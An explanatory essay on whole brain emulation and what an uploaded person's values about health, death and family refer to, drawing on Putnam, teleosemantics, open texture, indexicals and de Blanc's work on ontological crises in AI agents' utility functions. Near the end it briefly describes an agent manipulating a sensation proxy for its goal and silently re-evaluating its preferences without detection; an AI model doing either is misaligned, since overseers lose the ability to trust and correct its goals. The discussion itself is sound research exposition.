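# What an Uploaded Mind's Values About Body, Death and Family Refer To

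## What changes for a person who becomes software?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a human mind on a computer. Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail, build a working model from the scan, and connect the model to a robot or virtual body so that it could perceive and act. Writers usually call the person, or apparent person, running on the computer an upload. The original is the biological human whose brain the engineers scanned. No one has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's, but philosophers, economists and neuroscientists have written a good deal about the prospect, partly because it tests ideas that people rarely have to question in ordinary life.

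Human values are among those ideas. People came to care about their health, survival and relatives when each person had one body and one life, and nobody could be duplicated. Suppose a woman named Mara wants to stay healthy, does not want to die and puts her daughter first. Engineers emulate her brain, and the upload reports wanting all of this as strongly as Mara did. Someone can now pause her, restart her from a stored state or run a second copy of her, and she has no living body to keep healthy. She still has these wants, but it is unclear what they now refer to.

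### Emulation and imitation

A program can sound like Mara without being an emulation of her. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever its internal workings. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the text's statistical patterns and can convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the actual memory or report that there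 was none.

The same difference applies to values. A diary model of Mara would write warmly about her daughter because Mara did, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to the attachment behind the entries. In an emulation, the processes that made Mara leave work early for a sick child would still be running. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate question, and one of degree, so a genuine emulation of Mara could still be a poor one.

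Some of what follows also depends on how Mara became software. The philosopher Chalmers (2014) describes several methods in *Mind Uploading*. Destructive uploading would freeze the brain, slice it and record it layer by layer. Gradual uploading would replace neurons one at a time with devices that had learned to do the same job. Nondestructive uploading would use a future imaging method and leave the biological Mara alive alongside her upload.

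Chalmers separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person. On the first, he imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that work perfectly, so that her behaviour never changes. It seems very unlikely that replacing a single neuron would end all her experience. If her experience faded slowly instead, she would lose most of it while insisting that nothing had happened, which also seems implausible. He concludes that she would most plausibly stay conscious throughout. The argument assumes that a computer can duplicate what neurons do, and theorists who think consciousness is essentially biological reject the conclusion. Chalmers is less sure about identity, because a perfect twin would share someone's entire organisation without being that person. He leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive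 uploading, but says he would hesitate to undergo it.

Deciding whether the upload is Mara or a new person doesn't settle what her values are about. Even a new person would have woken up with wants that formed in Mara's life, and in either case it is unclear whom, if anyone, "my daughter" refers to in her thoughts. This question loses most of its interest only if there is no one there to want anything.

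### How far the research has got

Emulation would start from a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses that connect them. Researchers have complete maps for a few small animals, including the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and the adult fruit fly. The fly's brain has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. For mammals, researchers have mapped only samples. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest human sample mapped at this level of detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain, and that experts had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Imaging a whole human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

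Large simulations can give a misleading impression of progress. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one by Lu and colleagues, who ran a network of 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on some 14,000 graphics processors. Lu's team estimated the wiring from brain imaging that cannot resolve single cells, so the network doesn't reproduce any person's actual synapses. It is also uncertain how much detail an emulation would need. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom, who drew up the field's first roadmap, gave estimates for a human emulation ranging from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second.

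Most of the news since then concerns flies. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded one. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claims that a model of over 125,000 neurons drove a virtual body and that a mouse would follow within two years. On screen the fly walked, groomed itself and fed. Carboncopies Foundation, which works on how to validate emulations, replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Its main objection is that the body model already contained the routines for walking and grooming, and the brain model merely switched them on. Even random signals might have looked like behaviour in such a body. The foundation also argues that a model without a particular individual's memories or synaptic strengths is generic and should not be called an upload, a test that bears directly on Mara. Mineault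 (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at a later wave of fly demonstrations and also concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

A more careful experiment followed in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a network of 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, kept the settings of an earlier published model, and placed the network in a simulated body. In nine arenas with walls, the simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but preserved each neuron's number of connections, the fly reached 18% with the same body. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the body alone produces the behaviour, although fixed rules still translated the firing of leg neurons into steps.

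The failures in that experiment matter at least as much for a human scan. Of 15 pathways whose role in living flies is known, seven passed every test. An escape circuit could not drive its muscle neuron until the researchers added by hand an electrical connection missing from the map. Other pathways worked only with background activity, which a map of dead tissue does not contain. Mineault adds that the exact strength and delay of each synapse are also missing. Троицкий вариант — Наука explains that the earlier fly model gives every neuron the same threshold and timing because no one can measure these cell by cell. The problem seems likely to persist in humans. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that full recordings of single neurons across a living human brain will remain out of reach, so engineers would have to infer how Mara's cells behave from how they look. The details they infer may include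 some of what makes her more anxious or more devoted than other people.

Forecasts vary with what people count as success. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, calls a coarse-grained model of the mouse brain feasible within five years. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a researcher who spent a year on the subject finds it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades. Only a faithful model of Mara herself would carry her values, and a coarse model of a species falls far short of that.

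It is also still unclear how much of a person engineers would need to emulate. Zanichelli and colleagues set out the case for including the body, which is that people's skills fit the limbs and muscles they learned with, and that hormones and other body chemistry continually shape mood, temperament and drives. Oxytocin, for instance, influences the bond between mothers and newborns. But patients who lose limbs or organs, or have a cochlea replaced, keep their memories and identity. These cases are good evidence about memory but weaker evidence about wants, because the patients still have a bloodstream and most of their glands.

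### What software allows and what it removes

If an emulation of Mara did run, its operators could do things to her that nobody can do to a biological person. Several of the details below come from *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), in which an economist describes a society of uploads, whom he calls "ems".

- Pausing: an operator stops the computation and resumes it later, and for Mara no time passes in between.
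- Restoring: an operator starts her again from a backup, a stored state that is not running. She loses whatever happened after the save. Hanson thinks uploads could afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of their own experience.
- Copying: a second machine runs the same state. The copy has Mara's memories and habits up to that moment and her own experiences afterwards.
- Changing speed: Hanson considers uploads who think a thousand times faster than humans and others who think a thousand times slower.
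- Editing: an engineer changes the model itself. Hanson assumes that only limited tweaks would work, since complex brains remain poorly understood. In Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly, a learning rule that weakened one set of synapses was enough to turn attraction to an odour into avoidance.
- Deletion: an operator erases the running process, its backups, or both.

Mara also loses her metabolism, so she no longer needs to eat or breathe, though the machine needs electricity and cooling. Hanson notes that uploads need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness or unexpected death. Pregnancy disappears too, because copying replaces it as the usual way of making new people. Ageing disappears only in part, because an upload has no tissue to wear out but its mind may still age. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, so that after a few centuries of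 experience an upload could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire.

Hanson's book is the most detailed scenario of such a world, and its conclusions depend heavily on his assumptions. He supposes that emulations are cheap to make and copy, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. Employers then copy the most productive workers until wages fall close to the cost of the hardware, and most wages go to about a thousand clans, each consisting of all the copies that descend from one original. This competition would also favour some characters over others. At any moment, most uploads are "spurs", short-lived copies that do one task and then end. Hanson believes uploads would not regard this as death. He concedes that strong global coordination could prevent mass copying, though he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. He also assumed that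 other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrived, which looks doubtful given the speed of AI development since 2016. Pausing or copying Mara would be possible even if none of these assumptions held, but how often it would happen, and who would choose it, depends on them a great deal.

People pursue emulation partly because they worry about AI. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI systems with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. The researcher writing for Asimov Press began with a similar hope, that imparting human thought and behaviour directly to AI models might bring them closer to human values, but is now less certain because AI has advanced so fast. Even if emulation arrived in time, an upload might feel all of Mara's devotion and direct it at something Mara would never have recognised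 as her daughter. The girl would then have lost the protection that devotion used to give her. A proposal to use uploads to carry human values therefore needs an account of what those values refer to after uploading.

### The parts of a value

Mara's devotion to her daughter has three parts. The first is a feeling or drive, such as the alarm she feels when the girl coughs at night and her urge to check on her. The second is the concept that directs the drive, which Mara uses to recognise the girl and think of her as *my daughter*. The third is the girl herself, whom the value is about. Thirst has the same structure in a simpler form: an urge to drink, an idea of water, and the water.

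A good enough scan would copy the drive and the concept, because both depend on how Mara's brain is arranged. The copy of the drive may be incomplete if part of it depends on hormones from elsewhere in the body, and engineers would then have to model those too or accept a duller version of the feeling. The scan would not copy Mara's daughter. Her wish to stay healthy is a stranger case, because it was about the body that the scan destroys or leaves behind. Philosophers disagree about what ties a concept to a thing in the world, so they also disagree about whether the copied concept still refers to its original object, refers to a new one or refers to nothing.

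In biological life, Mara hardly ever has to ask what her fear of death is a fear of. When a human body stops for good, that person's experience ends, as far as anyone can tell, and she is permanently absent from the lives of those who knew her. Because these three things happen together, Mara would look both ways before crossing the road whether she feared one of them or all three. Nothing in her upbringing required her to decide which she feared, and she could use the word "death" correctly all her life without deciding.

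Her other values rest on similar bundles of features. A healthy body is usually one that works, does not hurt and will last. Her daughter is the girl she gave birth to and raised, who shares her genes and is the only person with that girl's memories. Chronic illness and adoption already separate some of these features, but most people rarely have to say which one matters most to them.

For an upload, the features of death routinely occur separately. A one-year pause stops Mara's experience and separates her from her daughter, but it is not permanent. Deleting her while a backup exists ends the running process but leaves a way to start her again. After a nondestructive scan, the biological Mara could die in hospital while the upload went on talking to her daughter every evening. Each case satisfies part of her old wish not to die, which staying alive used to satisfy all at once. Her life before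 the scan is little help in deciding which part she wanted, because everything she did to stay alive protected all the parts together.

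## What decides what a value is about?

Six months after the scan, Mara's upload lives in a virtual body and can climb stairs without getting breathless. She has no aches, and the engineers' weekly checks find no faults in the model. "I'm healthy," she tells her daughter. Whether she is right depends on what "healthy" refers to when she uses it, and philosophers have several rival accounts of how words and concepts come to refer to things.

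Philosophers developed most of these accounts for words, but they also apply to wants. Hilary Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, points out that most people want a gold wedding ring to be gold and not just look like it. A woman whose ring is brass hasn't got what she wanted, even if she never finds out. Whether she has what she wanted depends on what "gold" refers to, though she may not know how to test for it. Someone who just likes the colour, however, can be happy with brass. Mara's wish to be healthy could be of either kind, and she can't tell which from how strongly she feels it.

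Some states of mind also need an object outside the head. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, points out that nobody can be jealous, in the ordinary sense of the word, of a rival who doesn't exist. He calls such states "wide" and calls states that presuppose nothing beyond the person who has them "narrow". Mara's love for her daughter is wide, so even a perfect scan would copy only the narrow part of it.

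### Counting the features

The traditional account treats a concept as a description. The concept refers to whatever has all the features in the description or, on the looser cluster version, enough of them. Mara's idea of a healthy person might be someone whose body works, doesn't hurt, fights off infections and will last, and in whom doctors find nothing wrong. The upload has no infections to fight off, and engineers rather than doctors examine her, but she has the other three features, so she may well count as healthy on the cluster version.

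Putnam objects that a thing can have all the familiar features of a kind without belonging to it. Something might look and taste like a lemon but turn out, under an electron microscope, to be a machine. He considers the sense in which it would still be a lemon "extremely deviant". A thing can also belong to a kind without having the features people expect. In an example he borrows from Rogers Albritton, scientists cut open some pencils, find nerves and organs, and then watch the pencils spawn. People would probably say that pencils had turned out to be organisms, although nearly everyone had assumed that pencils are manufactured.

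A defender of the cluster view could add deeper features to the list, such as growing on trees, but those features raise the same question. A machine lemon might "grow" on a machine tree, and Putnam notes that anyone who denies that this is real growing is already relying on the underlying nature of growth. Mara would run into the same difficulty if her description of health included sleeping well and healing quickly. Someone would still have to decide whether a paused program sleeps and whether a file restored from a backup heals, and those words are no clearer than "healthy".

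The account still has much in its favor. Putnam himself accepts that some words work this way, including the names of some diseases. Doctors found that all cases of tuberculosis share a cause, but that cases of some other diseases share only a set of symptoms. If health resembles the second group, counting features is the right method, though it remains unclear how many features are enough and which ones count most.

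### Twin Earth

Putnam's own account starts from the things words refer to. He argues that no notion of meaning could satisfy two assumptions that philosophers had long held together: that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it applies to.

Putnam imagines a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth, down to its people speaking English. But the liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound he abbreviates as XYZ, not H<sub>2</sub>O, and under normal conditions nobody can tell the two apart. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knows the chemistry, Oscar lives on Earth and has a duplicate on Twin Earth with the same thoughts and feelings, and matching beliefs about the liquid each calls "water". According to Putnam, Oscar's word refers to H<sub>2</sub>O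 and his duplicate's refers to XYZ. Chemists who later discovered the difference would say that XYZ had never been water, not that the word had changed its meaning. Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". The two men refer to different liquids while in the same psychological state, so that state can't be what fixes the reference.

Putnam also explains what does fix a word's reference. When someone points at a glass and calls the contents water, she means this liquid and anything that is the same liquid, whatever turns out to make it the same. If the glass contains gin, she will withdraw the definition. She doesn't need to know the chemistry herself, because speakers depend on one another. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he still referred to elms when he said "elm", because other people could tell the difference. He calls this the division of linguistic labour.

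Mara learned the word "healthy" from examples, such as thriving babies, her own body on good days and patients whom doctors had sent home. On Putnam's account, the word refers to whatever relevant condition those examples shared, and she left the details to doctors. All the examples were living bodies. If what they shared was a state of living tissue, her upload is neither healthy nor ill, and is wrong to call herself healthy however well she feels. Someone from a community that had always consisted of software could use the same word with the same feelings and be right, because her examples would have been programs in good running order. Putnam makes a similar point about pencils. If ours are artefacts, the living "pencils" of another planet aren't pencils, but if ours had been alive all along, they would be.

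Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, notes that on such historical accounts a word's reference doesn't change as soon as its users' surroundings do, but that meanings do shift eventually. "Meat", for example, once meant solid food in general. On the day after the scan, Mara's "healthy" would still be about bodies. After a century among uploads, it might be about software, and she might not have noticed the change.

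A well-known difficulty is that the same example belongs to many kinds at once. Anyone who pointed out a healthy child to Mara was also pointing out a child who was alive, energetic and not in pain. *Externalism without Essentialism* raises the related objection that Putnam's verdict about Twin Earth requires a belief in fixed essences, which it argues is untenable given how scientists classify things.

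Putnam has a partial answer. He holds that two samples are the same liquid if they share their important properties, and that which properties are important depends on people's interests. Usually the important property is what the liquid consists of, but someone who uses XYZ as water might reasonably call it water. He also imagines finding animals on Mars that look just like tigers but have a silicon-based chemistry, and says only that whether they would be tigers "depends on the context." Some words also cover more than one hidden structure, such as "jade," which applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ chemically but have the same texture.

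This answer works well for water, since people's interests in it were clear enough. It works less well for health, because nobody is sure what Mara's interest in it was. If she was interested in having sound tissue, the word doesn't apply to the upload, but if she was interested in being able to climb stairs and carry her daughter, it may.

### What evolution built the concern for

Another family of theories, known as teleosemantics, holds that what a mental state is about depends at least partly on functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. An item's function is usually the effect for which natural selection, or some similar process, preserved things of its type. For example, the heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because that is the effect for which selection preserved hearts.

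Functions help explain mistakes because a mechanism can fail to perform its function. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has that function, which is why doctors can say it is malfunctioning. If a thought were instead about whatever caused it, someone who glimpsed crumpled paper blowing down the street and thought "cat" couldn't be wrong, because the paper would be part of what her thought was about.

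Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first such theories, focuses on the "consumer" of a representation, the creature or system that uses it. *Teleosemantics* illustrates the idea with monkeys that give different alarm calls for different predators. The listeners run up a tree at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. The first call represents a leopard because running up a tree is the right way to survive one.

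Mara's feeling that she is unwell has consumers of this kind. It makes her rest, avoid certain food and see a doctor. Those responses helped her ancestors when their organs were failing, so on this account "unhealthy" would refer to organ failure and "healthy" to organs doing their jobs. Karen Neander's definition of a biological function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, makes the account stricter. It says that an organ's function is what earlier organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors and their relatives reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. A simulated pineal gland doesn't grow from genes, so by her definition it has no function and can't malfunction.

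Other theorists, including Christopher Boorse, count functioning as abnormal when it is statistically unusual. An upload could then be healthy by comparison with other uploads, but there would be no other uploads to compare the first one with.

The best-known objection to teleosemantics concerns Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. The duplicate talks like Davidson, but he has no history of evolution or learning, so according to the theory his thoughts aren't about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports from an informal survey that this result did more than anything else to keep sympathetic colleagues from accepting the theory.

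Mara's upload has a stronger claim than Swampman to having thoughts about things. The upload's model has its structure because engineers copied it from Mara's brain, and Mara learned many of her concepts. Several of these theorists also accept learning as a source of functions, and the upload can plausibly inherit that history. Swampman may be a good reason to doubt teleosemantics, but the case doesn't show that the upload's thoughts are about nothing.

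It is harder to say which function a mechanism has. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this the main objection to such theories. Fred Dretske's example is an ocean bacterium that contains tiny magnets. They pull it towards magnetic north, which in its home waters is also down, towards the low-oxygen sediment where it thrives. Someone who holds a bar magnet above the bacterium can lure it upwards to its death. The magnets then give a false indication if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate north. Because selection favoured both effects together, it doesn't easily settle which one is the function.

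A dislike of illness like Mara's kept her ancestors' tissue intact, kept them active and helped them have children. An emulation separates these effects much as the bar magnet separates north from sediment. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, argues that a careful reading of Millikan's theory resolves worries about indeterminate functions and about new kinds of mental state. Even so, a trait can lose its function. Penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight, so some philosophers count only recent selection. If operators kept copying the uploads that stayed in good running order, concern for health might eventually acquire a function related to software.

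None of this shows that the function of a concern is what a person values. Evolution gave people appetites that tended to spread their genes, but hardly anyone sets out to spread genes. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides say that organisms carry out inherited adaptations rather than working out how to leave the most descendants. So people eat what tastes sweet, including sweeteners with no calories, and want sex while using contraception. A couple who use contraception successfully have got what they wanted, but they would have failed if their values were identical with the evolved function of sexual desire.

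Defenders can reply that a desire's function is its nearest effect, such as getting food, rather than the reproduction that used to follow. That avoids the absurd result about contraception, but the nearest effects of wanting to be healthy are again several effects that occurred together. Supporters of teleosemantics also generally accept that a claim about function doesn't by itself imply that anyone ought to do anything. Mara could agree with a biologist about what her concern for health evolved to do and still care mainly about being able to pick her daughter up.

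### Cases that past use never settled

Any definite answer from these accounts depends on Mara's concept having already covered uploads or already excluded them, and perhaps it did neither. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most ordinary concepts have "open texture", meaning that however carefully people define a word, an unforeseen case can arise that the definition doesn't settle. He asked what someone should call an animal that looked just like a cat but grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. People can have no answer to this even if they are confident about every cat they have met.

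Mark Wilson illustrated the idea in 1982 with a story about islanders who see their first aeroplane. In the version told in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman 1999), every bird on a remote island flies and nothing else does. The islanders call these creatures "aves" and have never needed to ask whether the word means "bird" or "flying thing". An islander named Edwin sees an aeroplane overhead and calls it an ave without hesitation. When it lands, he concludes that not all aves are alive.

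But if Edwin had first come across the aeroplane on the ground, he would have said just as confidently that it wasn't an ave. When he saw it take off, he would have concluded that some things fly without being aves. In both versions he believes he has used the word in the same sense all his life, and his neighbours agree. His habits were the same in both versions until that day, so whether he called the aeroplane an ave depended on whether he saw it first in the air or on the ground.

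Gold is a real example, or nearly one. According to Jackman, platinum passed the standard tests for gold until chemists learned to distinguish the two metals in the eighteenth century. Very little platinum was in circulation then, so people treated it as something they had mistaken for gold. Large deposits turned up in South Africa in the 1920s. If that platinum had circulated before modern chemistry, people might have concluded that there were two kinds of gold, just as there are two kinds of jade.

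Mara's first days as an upload could matter in the same way. Suppose she wakes in a virtual body and a doctor asks her to touch her toes. She feels fine, says she is healthy, and later learns that health doesn't require flesh. In another version, she first sees a video of her biological self in bed with a fever, with her own software running on the computer beside it. She says the woman in bed is ill, and that "ill" and "healthy" don't apply to a program. In both versions she feels she is only saying what she always meant, so that feeling is poor evidence of what she meant. Whoever arranges her first week could also influence the result, perhaps without intending to.

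Philosophers disagree about what the earlier speakers in such cases meant. According to Jackman, Wilson thought they had meant something indeterminate. Jackman thinks that later use helps to settle what they meant all along, a view he calls temporal externalism. He says this doesn't require the future to change the past, because the relation isn't causal. A claim made in 1995 that Clinton would win again in 1996 was true because he did win, but the election didn't cause anything in 1995. Jackman argues that a word belongs to a practice that continues over time, so later stages of the practice can help to determine which practice it was.

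Gary Ebbs raises a stronger objection. He points out that however much use accumulates, another unforeseen case could always divide it, so future use would never make a word's meaning completely definite. Jackman answers that speakers needn't suppose their words are already completely definite. They can treat definiteness as something they are committed to working towards as cases come up. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* (2024) raises another strong objection, that temporal externalism presupposes a belief about future linguistic practices without explaining how that belief is related to what later happens. When Mara hoped at thirty to stay healthy, for example, she had no view at all about how uploads would talk.

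Temporal externalism also has the uncomfortable consequence that, if a later community of uploads helps to settle what Mara meant, a company that decides which uploads run has some influence over what she wanted years before she met it. Jackman's *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* offers some protection, because it applies the theory only to changes in use that people make because they have learned something, and not to changes they make because it suits them. The theory therefore wouldn't apply if an employer started calling uploads healthy to save on medical cover, since the employer wouldn't have learned anything about health.

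### "I" and "my daughter"

Some of Mara's values refer to herself, and what they are about is decided differently than it is for her wish to be healthy. Putnam notes that he and a duplicate may have exactly the same concept of themselves when each thinks "I have a headache", yet each is thinking about a different person. "I" is an indexical, a word whose meaning stays constant but whose reference depends on who uses it.

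John Perry showed in 1979 why people can't replace these words with descriptions. He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn bag and tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the bag only when he thought "I am making a mess".

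David Lewis took the point further in the same year. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Lewis concluded that beliefs and desires about oneself are attitudes towards properties, not towards ways the world might be. When Mara wants to survive, she wants to be someone who survives, which is different from wanting the world to contain a survivor called Mara.

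Suppose an operator copies her onto a second machine, then announces that only one of the two machines can stay on. Each copy wants to keep running. They have the same values and may agree on every fact about the two machines, but only one of them can get what she wants. If they both wanted a war to end instead, they would not be in conflict, because the same outcome would satisfy both.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have argued that Perry's story is less special than it looks, because people often know something under one name and miss it under another. They may be right about why Perry fixed the bag. But the two copies' conflict would remain even if each knew which one she was, so learning more names for each other wouldn't resolve it.

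"My daughter" is more complicated. Just after the copying, both uploads remember the same girl and want her to do well, although they may both want to be the one who reads to her at bedtime. Suppose the girl then becomes an upload too, an operator copies her, and each Mara brings up one of the copies. If "my daughter" means the daughter of whoever is thinking, the two mothers now put different girls first and will want different things if only one girl can have the better machine. If the phrase works more like a name for the girl Mara gave birth to, both mothers still mean her. For ordinary parents, both readings pick out the same child, so they don't have to choose between them.

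### Discovery or decision

If Putnam is right and healthy bodies share some hidden nature, physiologists could discover it, and Mara could be wrong about her own health for years, just as people in 1750 could have been wrong about a glass of XYZ. Under teleosemantics, what her concept of health refers to would also have to be discovered, from the history of selection, and her own opinion would count for very little. But the findings would be about her concept, and she would still have to ask whether she cared about what it had evolved to track.

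On the cluster view, Mara can observe which features her upload has, but if her past doesn't settle which matter most, she has to decide. Open texture leaves more for her to decide, within limits. Jackman requires a new reading to preserve enough of the already well-established beliefs and uses, and to have no rival that preserves many more. Mara could perhaps extend "healthy" to a program that runs well, but not to any program that pays its bills.

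The indexical "I" refers to whoever uses it, so neither Lewis's gods nor a newly copied Mara has to decide what it means. Mara can find out which copy she is by reading the label on her machine. But she can't learn from the label whether her love is for whoever counts as "my daughter" or for the particular girl she remembers.

Health seems closer to jade than to water. Sound tissue, strength and freedom from pain nearly always occurred together, and no single hidden structure obviously explains why Mara cared about all of them. If health is like jade, research will answer only part of the question of what she values, and she will have to decide the rest. She can at least keep her decision from depending on the accidents of her first week by imagining that she had learned the same facts in a different order and asking whether she would still call herself healthy.

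## Can old values be translated into a new picture of the world?

Researchers who design artificial agents face a version of Mara's problem simple enough to state exactly. They usually describe an agent's goal with a utility function, which gives each possible state of the world a number, higher for states the agent prefers. The function covers only the states in the agent's ontology, its picture of what kinds of things and states there are. If the agent later adopts a different ontology, its goal may not apply to anything in the new one. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis and proposes a way to resolve it.

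He gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the agent's new ontology may not mention them. The room is as warm as before, but the agent can no longer tell whether it is achieving its goal.

A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensations, since the range of possible sensations stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world, and a signal inside the agent is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. Mara would reject it too, because she wants her daughter to be safe, and convincing pictures of a safe daughter wouldn't make her so.

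### A corridor with an extra position

De Blanc calls the old ontology O<sub>0</sub> and the new one O<sub>1</sub>. The agent's utility function U gives a number to every state in O<sub>0</sub>. He looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. To value a new state x, the agent finds the old state that x corresponds to and looks up its number. The value of x is therefore U(φ(x)), and the new utility function is U∘φ. The map can also be uncertain. If x corresponds to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, its value is the average of their two numbers, weighted by those probabilities.

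The result depends entirely on how the agent chooses φ. De Blanc wants the choice to depend on the structure of the two models, not on the states' names. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should come close. To find such a map, he adds a second one, φ<sup>−1</sup>, from old states to new ones, and tests how well the pair preserves predictions. The agent translates a new state into the old model, works out there what some action would do, and translates the result back. This should be as close as possible to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold when the test starts from the old model.

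In symbols, φ<sup>−1</sup>T<sub>0</sub>φ should be close to T<sub>1</sub> for every action, where T<sub>0</sub> and T<sub>1</sub> are tables of the probabilities that the action leads from one state to another. The agent should also expect the same sensations from a state and its translation. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the worse one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

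De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it pushes against an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc thinks the agent should most plausibly still go to the right end, though he allows, as a stretch, that it might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it expected.

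A simple program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. This is the best φ it found in 10 runs:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows which old positions a new position corresponds to. The new ends match the old ends, and the new middle position corresponds about equally to the old second and third positions. Under the agent's goal, the five new positions are worth 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent walks to the right end, as de Blanc hoped.

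This goal happens to avoid the only doubtful column. If the agent had wanted to stand at the old second position, the new values would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, and it would treat standing in the middle as half a success, even though its original goal allowed no partial success. The 0.503 measures how well two positions correspond, but the method uses it as a measure of how much the agent wants to be there. That is sensible for some goals. An agent that wanted to be as far right as possible, and valued the old positions at 0, 1, 2 and 3, would value the new middle at about 1.5, which seems right.

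De Blanc says his method is ad hoc, works only for a certain class of models and would take too much computing for large ones. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes writers on the subject for typically choosing examples in which it is fairly obvious what people would want, and the corridor example is one of these. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) treats De Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt that covers small changes, and says much work remains on how well a model's answers hold up when the model changes.

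The most important limit for Mara is that de Blanc assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. He lists their replacement as an open problem, and uploading replaces both. Mara now sees through cameras, and she may be able to give commands such as "copy me". The method compares the two models one action at a time, but her old model contains no prediction about what happens when she copies herself.

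Engineers could avoid this problem by sending her emulated brain the same nerve signals that a body would have sent, but the method would then be too permissive. Since φ depends only on structure, it would match a simulated staircase and a real one to the same staircase in her old picture of the world as long as they behaved alike, and U∘φ would assign them equal value. It would also match a good enough simulation of her daughter to her daughter. On Twin Earth it would count XYZ as water, though Putnam argued that XYZ is not water.

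### When the agent is a person

De Blanc ended his paper by suggesting that researchers find out how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. Wei Dai took up the subject in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and pictures the world as made of everyday objects. A prankster replaces that picture with modern particle physics. The robot's goal is about coins, but its new picture contains only particles, so it crashes.

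A crash is easy to notice, but according to the reference entry *ontological crisis*, an artificial agent might instead re-evaluate its preferences in a way that nobody detects until something goes wrong.

Dai thinks people's everyday picture of the world resembles the robot's. In it, oneself, other people and "dumb matter" are basic kinds of thing. Pain seems to come attached to a person like a label, and someone can be selfish just by favouring whatever she has labelled "SELF". Physics contains no such labels. People can learn physics without crashing because they never fully switch to the new picture, but keep the everyday one, along with their values, and consult physics when they need a better prediction. Dai calls this "rather clever" because it spares people from deciding which patterns of particles amount to a pain or a self.

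He doubts that it would still work if people had vast numbers of copies or merged into group minds. Two copies of Mara would put the "SELF" label on different objects, just as they mean different people by "I". A lawyer Mara had hired to look after her interests would have to work out whose interests to protect.

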